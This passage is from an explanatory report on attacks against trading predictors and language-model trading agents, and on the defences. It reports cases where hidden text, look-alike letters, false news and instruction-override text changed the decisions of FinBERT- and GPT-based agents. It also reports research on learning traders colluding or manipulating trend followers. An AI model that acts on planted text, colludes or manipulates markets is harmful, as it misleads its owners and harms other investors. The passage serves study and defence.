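| LSTM | 36.4% | 35.5% | 21.8% |

The chosen orders were worth $10,000 to $27,000 on average and made up no more than 0.4% of the shares in the book. Nvidia was much harder to attack, with accuracy falling by at most 8 points. Its shares cost about $180, compared with $9 for Ford, and traded about a fifth as much, so adding even one share was a coarse adjustment.

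Goldblum and colleagues call this scenario entirely unrealistic, since no outsider knows the future or a rival's private model. Their second experiment is closer to what an outsider could attempt. They used past data and a model of their own to prepare a fixed pattern of orders, then added it to unseen minutes of Ford trading. They counted only the minutes that the victim model had classified correctly and that were not already in the attacker's chosen class. A pattern prepared on the network of ordinary layers made the LSTM predict the chosen class in 40% of those minutes, with orders amounting to 0.8% of the book.

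The LSTM had looked safest of the three under direct attack on Ford, but Goldblum and colleagues suspect that it only hid the information their search program relied on. A firm that tests its predictor with only one kind of attack could easily conclude, wrongly, that the predictor is safe.

The 40% may not carry over to better predictors. These models barely beat guessing, so a small change to their inputs may be enough to change their answers. Goldblum and colleagues counter that profitable models typically beat simple baselines by only a few points. The experiment used recorded market data, so other traders could not react to the inserted orders. It also had no rule for turning predictions into trades, so it measured wrong predictions rather than losses. The researchers put the attacker's average cost at less than a dollar, but that excludes fees and assumes prices rise about as often as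 they fall. Albers and colleagues found with real orders that prices tend to move against an order after it fills, so the true cost is probably higher.

Speed is another obstacle. Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2021) object in *Taking Over the Stock Market* that a busy share's order book can change completely before the attacker's orders take effect. If so, cheap, heavily traded shares like Ford, which were the easiest to attack in the replay, may be among the hardest to attack in a live market.

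### How the input's layout magnifies a small order

As an earlier example showed, a single share offered at an empty price moves every deeper level of DeepLOB's input into different columns. Wu, Mahfouz and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust Representations of Limit Orders Books for Deep Learning Models*, measured the size of this effect by adding four orders of one share each to an invented order book. The entries in the usual layout changed by a total of nearly 400, while those in a layout with one column per price changed by 4.

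The J.P. Morgan team then trained several models on the Finnish dataset FI-2010 and tested them on order books with minimum-sized orders added in the gaps between existing prices. These orders did not change the mid-price, so the correct answers stayed the same. With orders added on both sides of the book, DeepLOB's accuracy fell from 77% to 51% and its F1-score from 0.77 to 0.40, slightly below that of logistic regression, a simple linear method. An LSTM without convolutional layers fell from 71% to 58% accuracy. DeepLOB's performance fell most, probably because its filters are designed for data in which neighbouring columns always have the same relation to each other.

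Wu and colleagues tried two other layouts. One lists the quantity at every price near the mid-price, including prices with no orders, and the other adds up these quantities from the mid-price outwards. With either layout, the extra orders changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Accuracy on normal data also improved. The LSTM rose from 71% to 77% with the cumulative layout, and another convolutional network reached 79%, compared with DeepLOB's 77%.

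Making a predictor sturdier without reducing its accuracy is rare, but the protection is narrow. Wu and colleagues tested their layouts against a fixed pattern of orders that exploits exactly the weakness those layouts remove, and did not search for the most damaging orders. Goldblum and colleagues attacked models that received a single average, which has no columns to shift, and carefully chosen orders still fooled them. The attack tested on FI-2010 needs no inside access, but the test assumes that the small orders stay in place and that nobody responds to them. The attack also matters less for shares with orders waiting at every price, because there are no gaps to fill.

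### Spoofing

People exploited order-book signals long before neural networks used them. In the first section's example book, buyers account for 1,900 of the 3,500 waiting shares, or 54%. Adding the false order for 5,000 shares at €9.99 raises that to 81%, although nobody new wants to buy. Lee's experiments suggested that much of a neural network's accuracy can come from the imbalance between buyers and sellers, so a predictor may make the same mistake as a person who trusts the display.

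The United States banned spoofing in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. An order legally counts as spoofing only if the trader already meant to cancel it when placing it. Justia's *United States v. Coscia* (2017) summarises a leading case, in which Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, commissioned a program that simultaneously placed small and large orders on opposite sides of the market to create an illusion of supply and demand. He received a 36-month prison sentence for spoofing and commodities fraud, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in August 2017.

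Traders cancel orders all the time, so the prosecution had to prove what Coscia intended when the program placed them. According to The Hedge Fund Journal's *‘Spoofing’ Conviction Upheld*, the court relied on statistics showing that Coscia accounted for 96% of all cancellations of Brent oil futures on one exchange during the period, and that only 0.08% of the large orders on another exchange were filled. Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge* reports the programmer's testimony that Coscia had asked for a program that would act "like a decoy". The court distinguished lawful orders, which a trader cancels because circumstances have changed, from orders that the trader never meant to have filled.

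Goldblum and colleagues' program produced a similar tactic, although it was given no information about spoofing. Some of its attacks concentrated orders at the edges of the book, away from the best prices, as spoofers do. But its simulated orders stayed in the book until someone traded at their price, so the definition above may not cover them, although broader rules against manipulation might. Such small orders would also be harder to spot than Coscia's large ones.

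The same kind of network can help to find suspicious orders. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) describes a model that predicts how each new order on a cryptocurrency exchange will affect the price, and uses that prediction to calculate what a spoofer could expect to gain. Over four days in December 2024, 31% of large orders could have spoofed the market. The calculation can't determine why somebody placed an order, so many of these orders may have been honest, and a detector based only on an order's likely effect might flag them anyway.

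### Tampering with the data feed

Nehemya and colleagues studied an attacker who changes the price data on its way to the agent, without placing any orders. This requires a dishonest or hacked broker, or an intercepted connection, which an ordinary trader does not have.

Researchers used one-minute price data for large American companies from September 2017 to February 2018. Three neural networks used 25 minutes of data to predict whether a share would rise or fall over the next five minutes, and were right about two-thirds of the time. For each network and share, the researchers calculated in advance one small, fixed change to the prices, intended to make the network always predict a rise. The change averaged about 0.02% of the price, or a few cents on a $141 share.

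Half of the true price movements in the test data were rises. With the altered prices, the networks predicted a rise more than 92% of the time on average, while random changes of the same size shifted their predictions by no more than two percentage points. In tests on IBM and Apple, changes calculated for one network also worked on the others, with success rates of 93% to 95%. Nehemya and colleagues attribute this to the networks' shared code for preparing the data. The attack was weakest in a week of February 2018 when the market fell sharply, because the researchers had prepared it on calmer days.

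An attack counts as successful here if it controls the predictions. The researchers did not simulate the resulting trades, and the agent would still have bought at the real market price, which the attacker had not changed.

### False and altered news

People who never trade can mislead an agent that uses news, and they can move a whole market. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites an estimate that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost $136 billion in value within three minutes. Wang and Saxena know of no published estimate of how many automated readers were involved. False reports can also have a financial motive. The University of Colorado (2025) describes one about the company Farmland Partners, created by people who had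 bet beforehand that the company's share price would fall.

Researchers have since tested language models against altered and invented news. IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet*, an early example, describes how changing a word or two in a quoted post could fool models that predict share prices. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, measured the effect of altered headlines on a complete trading system. The system combined an LSTM's price forecasts with a language model's assessment of headlines, and traded ten large American shares in a backtest from February 2024 to April 2025. The attacker could alter the headlines about one company on one day, either by using look-alike letters in the company's name or by adding text that human readers cannot see.

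When the system used FinBERT, a language model for financial text, look-alike letters made it fail to link 99% of the headlines to the right company, and hidden text reversed the model's judgement of 66%. The system returned 19.2% without an attack. A single day of altered headlines lowered this return by an average of 3.7 percentage points with look-alike letters and 3.2 with hidden text.

That is a surprisingly large effect for one day's headlines. The largest drop in return, 17.7 points, came from altering Tesla headlines on 28 February 2024. Altering Nvidia headlines the next day raised the return by 4.6 points. Both days fall near the start of the backtest, so one different trade could change how much money was available for all the later ones. Comparing the attack with random one-day changes to the agent's decisions would show how much of the damage was specific to the attack.

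The attacker in this study must control a headline before the system receives it, as a dishonest editor could. Rizvani and colleagues surveyed 27 finance practitioners, and 24 found it at least somewhat realistic that manipulated news could cause a wrong trade. But the question did not ask about these particular techniques, and the researchers chose whom to invite.

*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) assumes still more access. Its program subtly altered real news and changed 26.67% of an agent's decisions in a simulation with Bitcoin data. Altered items made up 69% of the news the agent retrieved. The program also learned from the agent's returns and past decisions, and could change the agent's instructions. An outsider would normally have none of these advantages.

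Wang and Saxena studied an attacker who can only post in public. In a test on historical prices, they gave invented news about 15 American shares to an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap language model. The false reports changed 62% of its decisions, compared with 14% for text that tried to override its instructions. The difference makes sense because the agent is instructed to act on news, so a false report can succeed without making it break any rule. On a smaller set of the strongest attacks, the rate was 65% for GPT-4o-mini, 44% for GPT-4o and 45% for GPT-5. The better models of late 2026 might be harder to mislead, but GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o.

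Wang and Saxena inserted the false reports directly into the agent's input, so these rates don't measure how often a false public post would reach the agent. The experiment also included no genuine reports denying the false claims, although such denials would soon appear in a real case.

Changing the agent's decisions does not always lose it money, either. In a two-month backtest with six shares, repeated false good news left the agent's $10,000 account an average of $1,309 better off than without the attack, because most of the shares happened to rise. The attack had made the agent take more risk, and whether that made money depended on the market. The account's largest drawdown grew by 7.9 percentage points.

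### What the defences cost

Adversarial training means adding manipulated examples with their correct answers to the training data. Nehemya and colleagues tried this against their own attack. When manipulated examples made up 40% of the retraining data, the attack's success rate fell from more than 90% to around 70%, but accuracy on normal data fell from almost 70% to slightly below 60%. An agent that trades on movements of 10 basis points at a cost of 2 needs 60% accuracy to break even. It would have given up its entire profit and still been easy to fool. (A firm can instead leave the network unchanged and trade only when small changes to the input would not alter the prediction.)

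Detecting manipulated prices worked no better. Nehemya and colleagues trained two detectors on the exact manipulation they would face, which real defenders would not know in advance. One still missed the altered data, and the other raised many false alarms. Both got worse over the following weeks. A detector needs a good model of normal price patterns to recognise abnormal ones, and building that model is nearly as hard as predicting the market.

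Comparing prices from several brokers is simpler and in principle doesn't reduce accuracy, but the trader has to pay for each feed, and small timing differences can look like tampering. It also helps only against corrupted feeds, not spoofing, because a spoofer's order is really in the exchange's book and every honest broker will report it.

Rizvani and colleagues wrote a program that replaces look-alike letters in headlines with ordinary ones. It stopped every attack of the type they had tested and took less than a tenth of a second per headline. Other substitutions could get past it, and stricter cleaning would damage some genuine headlines. Choosing a sturdier language model protects against more kinds of attack but may reduce profits, as four of their ten models illustrate.

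| Language model | Return without attack | Headlines linked correctly under attack | Average change in return | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinLLaMA | 19.5% | 11% | 3.9 points | −16.0 points |
| FinBERT | 19.2% | 1% | 4.5 points | −17.7 points |
| O3 | 16.8% | 88% | 0.5 points | −2.0 points |
| GPT-5 | 15.8% | 50% | 2.0 points | −7.0 points |

These figures are for attacks that use look-alike letters, and the average ignores whether a change was a gain or a loss. Even if every change were a loss, O3 would give a better average return than FinLLaMA only if the chance of such an attack during the 14 months were above about 80%. An owner who worries more about the worst case could reasonably choose O3 anyway. The 2.7-point gap in normal returns comes from a single backtest and may be partly luck.

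Cleaning cannot remove a plainly written lie, such as a false report of a chief executive's arrest, because it has the same form as a true report and no filter can tell them apart from the text alone. In Wang and Saxena's tests, removing superficial signs of credibility made some of the most effective false reports harmless. But real news contains the same signs, so a filter that blocked reports containing them would also stop the agent from reacting to real events.

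Dividing the work among several language models helped in some arrangements. When three analyst models assessed the situation separately and another model combined their views before the trading model decided, false reports changed 9% of decisions instead of 75%. When the analysts debated with one another, the figure was 74%, apparently because they came to agree on the false report. In a small check with eight shares, the first arrangement's success was not simply due to trading less. The several extra model calls take time, which matters little to an agent that trades once a day but could remove the advantage of one that relies on reacting quickly to news.

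Liu and colleagues report that giving the agent structured evidence from past prices also made it more robust. Such evidence can expose a story that conflicts with the market, but a false report of a very recent event may not conflict with any past price. Independent confirmation would be a better test. Wang and Saxena recommend it, along with a limit on how far one unconfirmed report can change a position, but they tested neither measure. Both would make the agent slower or more cautious when the news is true.

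After an attack, a firm also needs to know which trades depended on the false information. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of language-model trading agents, found only one system, NextFund, that logs how evidence led to each trade. Without such a log, the firm may be unable to tell which positions to reconsider.

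## What happens when many agents react to one another

Agents can also mislead one another without anyone intending it. If several of them use similar predictors, they can all make the same mistake from the same order book. Their orders move the price, and the new price becomes the next input for every other agent in the market.

The first section's example order book has bids for 400 shares at €10.00, 600 at €9.99 and 900 at €9.98. Suppose few buyers are waiting below €9.98: 300 shares at €9.95, 500 at €9.90, 1,000 at €9.80 and 400 at €9.60. Ten agents own 200 shares each. At any moment, each has a 10% chance of wrongly predicting "down", and an agent that predicts "down" sells all its shares immediately.

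If the agents make their mistakes independently, on average one of them sells 200 shares, which buyers at the best bid can easily absorb because they want 400. If the agents all use the same predictor, they all sell together one time in ten and none of them sell otherwise. Average sales are the same, but when the agents do sell, 2,000 shares reach the market at once. The table shows what happens next if the ask stays at €10.02. Some of the other agents have a stop-loss limit, a price at which they sell to prevent further losses.

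| Who sells | Shares sold | Best bid afterwards (€) | Mid-price afterwards (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | 0 | 10.00 | 10.010 |
| Ten agents with the same false "down" | 2,000 | 9.95 | 9.985 |
| Five agents with a stop-loss limit at a mid-price of €9.99 | 1,000 | 9.80 | 9.910 |
| Four agents whose predictors now classify the fall as a trend | 800 | 9.60 | 9.810 |

The mid-price has fallen 2%, although nothing about the company has changed. If the agents made mistakes independently, this chain would almost never start. Even nine agents selling together would leave the mid-price at €10.00, above the stop-loss limit, so ten would have to err at the same moment, and the chance of that is one in ten billion.

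The original prediction had no basis, but it came true because the agents acted on it, so a monitor that tracks accuracy would count it as correct. To detect the problem, a firm would have to notice that its orders were filling at worse prices than expected.

### Weak correlation and thin order books

Real agents are never perfectly alike, but they don't need to be. If n agents each sell with probability p, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the number that sell at once has a standard deviation of

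√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

If 100 agents each have a 10% chance of selling, ten sell on average. The standard deviation of the number selling is 3 if the agents are independent, 9.9 if the correlation between each pair is 0.1, and 30 if they are identical. A correlation of 0.1 would be hard to notice when comparing two agents, yet it more than triples the swings in total selling. Adding more agents does little to reduce the swings as a proportion of the number of agents, because only the independent part of their errors averages out.

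How far the price then falls depends on how strongly it feeds back into selling. Suppose each fall of 0.1% triggers the sale of another 1,000 shares, and selling 1,000 shares lowers the price by 0.05%. Each fall then causes a further one half its size. If b is this fraction, the total fall is

initial fall × (1 + b + b² + …) = initial fall / (1 − b)

The total fall is twice the initial fall when b is 0.5 and five times the initial fall when b is 0.8. If half of the buyers withdraw their orders because the market looks dangerous, the same sales move the price about twice as far, which raises a b of 0.5 to 1. The formula then has no finite answer, and the price keeps falling until the sellers run out of shares, new buyers arrive or the exchange stops trading.

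Agents that buy after a fall reduce b. A market full of fast agents can therefore be stable as long as enough of them are designed to buy when others sell and have the money to do so.

### Similar models, similar data and similar limits

Agents can behave alike for several reasons, which call for different remedies. The most obvious reason is that they use similar models. The price manipulations that Nehemya and colleagues designed for some networks also worked on others, which suggests that separately trained networks can share weaknesses. Prata and colleagues combined 15 networks and failed to improve accuracy. This is weak evidence of shared weaknesses, because combining models helps most when they make different mistakes, but a combination can also fail because its own training went badly.

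Quite different models can also make the same mistake if they receive the same data. Almost any program that could process news text would have classified the false 2013 report of explosions at the White House as bad news. Replacing a neural network with decision trees does not reduce this risk if the firm keeps the same data supplier.

Risk limits can make agents act alike even when their price predictions differ. A common rule sizes a position by dividing a fixed risk budget by the asset's recent volatility. With a budget of €1,000 and daily volatility of 1%, the agent may hold €100,000 of shares. If volatility doubles, it may hold only €50,000, whatever it predicts. Every agent with this rule then has to halve its position at about the same time. Agents that had sold short do this by buying, so the rule pushes the price down only if most of the agents own the share.

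No single firm can measure this similarity, because it can't see its rivals' models, data or positions. Even if its own tests are excellent, they may show nothing about whether a hundred other firms would sell on the same day.

### August 2007: forced sales among similar funds

In the second week of August 2007, a number of hedge funds that chose shares by statistical rules suffered sudden, heavy losses. Khandani and Lo (2007) investigated in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*. Funds keep their trades secret, so the researchers applied a simple strategy to real share prices and calculated how it would have done. Each day, the strategy buys shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better:

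position in a share = −(its return yesterday − average return yesterday) / number of shares

The strategy lost 1.2% on Tuesday 7 August, 2.8% on Wednesday and 2.9% on Thursday, then gained 5.9% on Friday. The overall market rose on both Tuesday and Wednesday, so a general fall in share prices cannot explain the first losses. A fund that had borrowed enough to hold four times these positions would have lost about a quarter of its capital in three days. It would have regained most of that on Friday if nobody had forced it to sell on Thursday.

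Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund had to close its positions quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage-related investments elsewhere. Its sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds also owned, and its purchases raised the prices of shares they had sold short. Those funds then reduced their own positions, which caused further losses. This remains an inference, because the researchers did not observe the funds' trades. Friday's rebound supports it, because bad news about hundreds of companies is very unlikely to have reversed within a day.

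Competition had also made the funds more fragile. The average daily return of the simulated strategy had fallen by roughly 90% since 1995, so a fund had to borrow more and hold larger positions to maintain its returns.

### 6 May 2010: the flash crash

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by the US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, describes events that took minutes. At 2:32 in the afternoon, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size had taken the investor more than five hours.

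High-frequency traders were among the first buyers, but they don't hold large positions for long and soon began to sell. In one 14-second period they passed more than 27,000 contracts back and forth and ended up with only about 200 more than before. This trading counted as volume, so the selling program sold faster even though there were few real buyers. The price of the futures fell 1.7% in about 15 seconds, and the value of waiting buy orders dropped to less than 1% of its level that morning.

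At 2:45:28 the exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds. The price then stabilized and later recovered. The disorder lasted longer in individual shares, where more than 20,000 trades took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from prices a few minutes earlier.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined records of individual transactions and found that the most active high-frequency traders did not trade differently when prices fell. The same behaviour had been harmless on the preceding days but contributed to a crash when there was unusual selling pressure, so a test on ordinary days would have found nothing wrong. Spoofing may also have contributed. Navinder Sarao, a British trader who had placed large orders in the futures market on the day of the crash, pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, but how much his orders mattered is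 disputed.

Deep learning caused neither episode. The 2010 selling program followed a fixed-percentage rule, and the strategy that reproduces the 2007 losses involves no training. Both episodes also came before deep networks became widely successful, starting with image recognition in 2012. They are strong evidence that automated traders can amplify a shock, because both studies used real market data. But they can't show whether replacing simple rules with neural networks would make such amplification more or less likely.

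### The Bank of England's warnings

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), argued in May 2024 that neural networks could make it more likely. Hall's *Monsters in the deep?* is a thought experiment about two trading agents. "Val" compares prices with what assets are really worth, while "Flo" predicts what other traders are about to do.

Val is dangerous if it succeeds, because investors move money to whatever performs best. If agents like Val outperform human traders, those traders leave the market. Hall thinks part of a market's diversity comes from human traders overlooking different things. Once firms agree on the best kind of model and can feed it all the readable data, nobody has a financial reason to pay for an alternative. As more money goes into the same strategy, profits also shrink and firms borrow more. Hall compares this with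 Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998 after Russia's financial crisis.

Hall also warned that similar stop-loss practices can cause correlated selling even when the models differ. The behaviour seen among high-frequency firms in flash crashes could spread to agents with much larger positions.

The historical comparison is good evidence that clever traders with similar strategies and borrowed money are dangerous. It is weaker evidence about neural networks, because it is only a guess that models will become identical as they improve. Hall calls this an "intuition" and accepts that agents trained on different data and over different horizons could be as diverse as people. Hall also suggests that AI models might first make markets more diverse and later make them less diverse.

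Flo would be harmful in another way, because an agent that profits from sudden price swings might learn to make them larger. This behaviour might stay hidden on ordinary days and appear only when a shock hits. Hall stressed that he was describing future agents, not something visible in the market at the time. According to the speech, the Dutch trading firms in the AFM's sample relied mostly on linear and logistic regression, which are much simpler methods than neural networks. Hall also understood that firms were using deep learning to find new signals and then building those signals into more predictable programs.

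Hall was still making this argument in November 2026. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports Hall's warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity provision, the supply of waiting orders that lets others trade.

In *Agents of change*, a June 2026 speech, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, put more emphasis on what the authorities can observe. She was concerned that agents may respond alike to the same trigger, especially if their goals have drifted from those their owners intended. Even if each firm uses its models well, someone also has to observe and contain what the models do together. Breeden suggested possible market-wide guardrails similar to circuit breakers. She also said that trading firms were mostly using autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research,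 though this could change quickly.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, gives the collective view of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee. Its summary refers to recent incidents that illustrated the difficulty of controlling both individual agents and "multi-agent dynamics". It links the growth of AI agents mainly to cyber and operational risks, and to firms' dependence on the same technologies and providers. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee also warned that agents responding to similar information could speed up movements of deposits and investments, even if each works as its owner intended.

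The same report gives a current example of this mechanism operating without AI. In many government bond markets, hedge funds follow similar strategies with a lot of borrowed money. According to the Bank of England, market intelligence suggests that their sales contributed to a rise in interest rates on French government bonds. Spillovers to other markets, including British government bonds, were limited. Similar strategies can therefore amplify a price movement without causing a wider crisis.

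### How much of this is happening now

Hall told a parliamentary committee on 15 October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). The warnings concern what might happen if firms adopt more autonomous agents, so they don't conflict with this assessment. The Bank's view of current use has changed little since. On 1 April 2026, the FPC said that firms had not yet deployed advanced AI in ways that posed a systemic risk but that the risk could rise rapidly (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*). In November, the committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited (Business Quarter).

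Of the firms that answered the full survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which closed in July, 80% used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover financial services in general, so an agent that sorts customers' complaints counts as much as one that trades. They are also percentages of firms, so they are not comparable with the 2024 finding that about 2% of AI *uses* were fully autonomous.

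The low numbers for autonomy are only partly reassuring, because counts of AI agents often leave out small neural networks with fixed trading rules. A thousand such programs could share data, errors and stop-loss limits. To judge this risk, the Bank would need to know how similar the programs' orders are, which adoption surveys don't measure.

Simulation is one way to study these interactions before a crisis. The Bank is working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organization owned by central banks, on a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the researchers will compare these models with managers that follow fixed rules, under controlled conditions, and look for what makes their decisions more or less alike. They also aim to examine how agents amplify a shock under stress and to try ways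 of changing the agents' behaviour. The project page, last updated in June, describes the work as ongoing and gives no results. Any results will concern language models that divide money among investments. That task is slower than, and quite different from, predicting the next second of an order book.

### Experiments in which AI herds less than people

Some evidence suggests that language models follow the crowd less than people do. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) repeated classic laboratory experiments on herding, using language models in place of human traders. Each trader receives a private clue about an asset's value, sees what earlier traders did, and then buys, sells or does nothing. A trader herds by ignoring the clue and copying the others.

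The language models relied mostly on their own clues and made more rational decisions than people had. This suggests that they might be less prone to the excitement that inflates price bubbles. But the researchers could induce the models to herd by explicitly guiding them to maximize profit, and most trading firms would want their agents to maximize profit.

Each trader in the experiment also gets a different clue, which removes the main reason to expect similar behaviour in a real market. If ten copies of one model receive the same headline, they may all sell without reacting to one another. Economists wouldn't call this herding, but the order book would look the same. Hansen and Lee's result is reassuring about copying, but it provides little evidence about shared errors.

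### Collusion without communication

Agents that learn from profit can also come to cooperate at other traders' expense. Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied this in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2024) by simulating a market in which several traders have private information about an asset's value. A trader who learns that the asset is underpriced wants to buy before the price reflects this, but buying raises the price. If all the informed traders buy cautiously, the price rises slowly and each earns more. Any one of them could temporarily earn even more by buying aggressively while the others remain cautious.

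The traders use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. It keeps a table with an estimated value Q for each action a in each situation s, and updates the entry after every trade:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next situation)

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much future profit counts relative to present profit. The program has no instruction to cooperate and cannot send messages. Yet according to Hall's summary of the work, the traders in some settings earned almost as much as a cartel would. Prices then contained less information, and the market became less liquid.

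In markets with little random trading, they do this by learning to react to prices. Suppose each of two traders earns 10 per round if both are cautious and 8 if both are aggressive, and a trader who is aggressive alone earns 15. If an unexpected price jump makes the other trader aggressive from then on, caution pays when

10 / (1 − δ) ≥ 15 + 8 × δ / (1 − δ)

This holds if δ is at least 5/7, or about 0.71. A program that trades every few seconds has almost no reason to value the next round less than the present one, so its δ will usually be well above that. The traders don't need to communicate directly, because each can infer from the price whether the other has been aggressive.

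This fails in a noisy market, where random orders can cause the same price jump. The traders still become cautious, but because of a flaw in how they learn. Suppose that luck raises or lowers the same two traders' profit on an aggressive order by 100, and that the order still averages 15 when the rival is cautious. With α at 0.1 and future profit left out for simplicity, one unlucky trade lowers an estimate of 15 to 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × (−85), or 5. The program now chooses the cautious order, which it estimates at 10, and once it stops experimenting it never corrects the error. A lucky trade raises the estimate to 25, but the program then keeps placing aggressive orders and the estimate drifts back towards 15, so only bad luck has a permanent effect. If every trader learns this way, all of them become too cautious, and together they earn more than competition would allow.

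This matters to anyone looking for evidence of collusion. In the noisy market, nobody punishes anybody and no trader responds to what the others do. An investigator who searched for threats or retaliation would find none, even though other investors get worse prices. (Who would be liable for such conduct is also hard to say.)

Both mechanisms need conditions that real markets may not provide. The number of informed traders has to be small. In a textbook version of the problem, a trader who stops cooperating takes everyone's profit for one round and gets nothing afterwards. With n traders, cooperation then requires δ to be at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two traders, 0.9 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. The traders also need a long time to learn in a market whose rules stay the same. A new competitor with a different learning method could profit from their caution and force them to trade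 more aggressively.

Whether agents can learn to cooperate also depends on their type. A model that only predicts prices, like those the AFM found in use, learns to match past prices rather than to earn a profit, so it can't discover either form of cooperation during training. A milder version can still arise with fixed rules if a developer repeatedly tries new settings and keeps whichever earn the most in live trading, because the developer and the program together are then learning from profit by trial and error.

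### Agents that plan ahead

A Q-learning agent evaluates actions by their past results. A planning agent uses a model of the market to predict where different sequences of actions would lead, then chooses among them. New work by Dou and Goldstein examines what informed traders with this ability might do. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports that such traders could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall.

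De Long, Shleifer and colleagues described a human version of this in 1990, showing that well-informed speculators can gain by buying early to attract trend followers. Suppose the speculators' purchases push a share's price from €10.00 to €10.10. Trend followers take the rise as a signal to buy and push the price to €10.30. The speculators sell to them on the way up, and the price later returns to €10.00. Each speculator is tempted to sell first, which would end the rise too soon, so they earn more if they coordinate and all wait.

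The traders in the planning research would therefore push the price away from the asset's value, whereas cautious traders who merely limit their orders keep information out of the price. The traders in the planning research also resemble Hall's Flo, which profits from instability and so has a reason to create it.

An agent that relies on a trend predictor could easily be the victim. If it buys on a "trend" that has mostly already happened, as in Lee's experiments, it is a positive-feedback investor. It can fall victim without receiving a false order or headline, because the price rise it detects is real.

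The scheme works only while the trend followers keep responding in the same way. If they lose money each time, their owners will eventually retrain or withdraw them. But if an agent trades once a day, its owner could take years to distinguish manipulation from bad luck.

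## Trading only when the prediction can be trusted

If an agent could recognise its less reliable predictions and abstain from trading on them, it would pay the spread less often and give manipulators fewer chances. Abstention requires a good measure of confidence, which a neural network's output probabilities usually don't provide.

### Why a stated probability can be wrong

The softmax function makes a network's outputs add up to 1, but it doesn't make them match how often the network is right. Training pushes them towards the true frequencies only on the training data. A large network can fit that data almost perfectly, noise included, and can then keep lowering the penalty −ln(p) by pushing p, the probability it gives the correct answer, closer to 1. On new data it makes more mistakes but stays just as confident. According to *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), modern networks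 classify more accurately than older ones, but their probabilities are less reliable.

To measure calibration, developers group predictions by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its predictions that were right. Here is an invented example with 1,000 predictions.

| Average confidence | Predictions | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 600 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
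| 0.70 | 300 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 0.62 | 0.28 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions:

0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.14 + 0.1 × 0.28 = 0.08

An agent that trades only at a confidence of 0.8 or more would use only the last group, where the gap is larger, at 0.28.

A small calibration error doesn't make a predictor useful either. One that always gives the long-run frequencies of up, stable and down is perfectly calibrated but gives a trader no new information. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) tested models that read company news and give probabilities for the next five days' move in S&P 500 shares. They kept the prices for January to July 2026 sealed until they had fixed their analysis. Their own model had a calibration error of only 0.057, because its probabilities hardly differed from the long-run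 frequencies. The commercial models were overconfident, with errors between 0.209 and 0.361.

### Temperature scaling

The usual correction divides all the network's scores by one number, the temperature T, before applying softmax:

probability of class i = e^(score i / T) / sum of e^(score j / T) over all classes

The developer picks the T that gives the highest probability to the outcomes observed in data the network was not trained on. The table shows the effect of three temperatures on the earlier scores of 1.3 for up, 0.7 for stable and 0 for down.

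| Temperature | Up | Stable | Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 1 (no change) | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

Temperature scaling does not change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. The best temperature is typically above 1 because networks are commonly overconfident (*On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, 2024).

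The correction can still change what the agent does. Suppose each rise or fall is 5 basis points and a round trip costs 2 basis points. With the uncorrected probabilities, buying has an expected profit of (0.55 − 0.15) × 5 − 2 = 0. If the right temperature is 2, buying has an expected loss of about 0.9 basis points, so the agent should not trade. An agent that also sizes its positions by confidence would lose more, for the reason given in the betting example.

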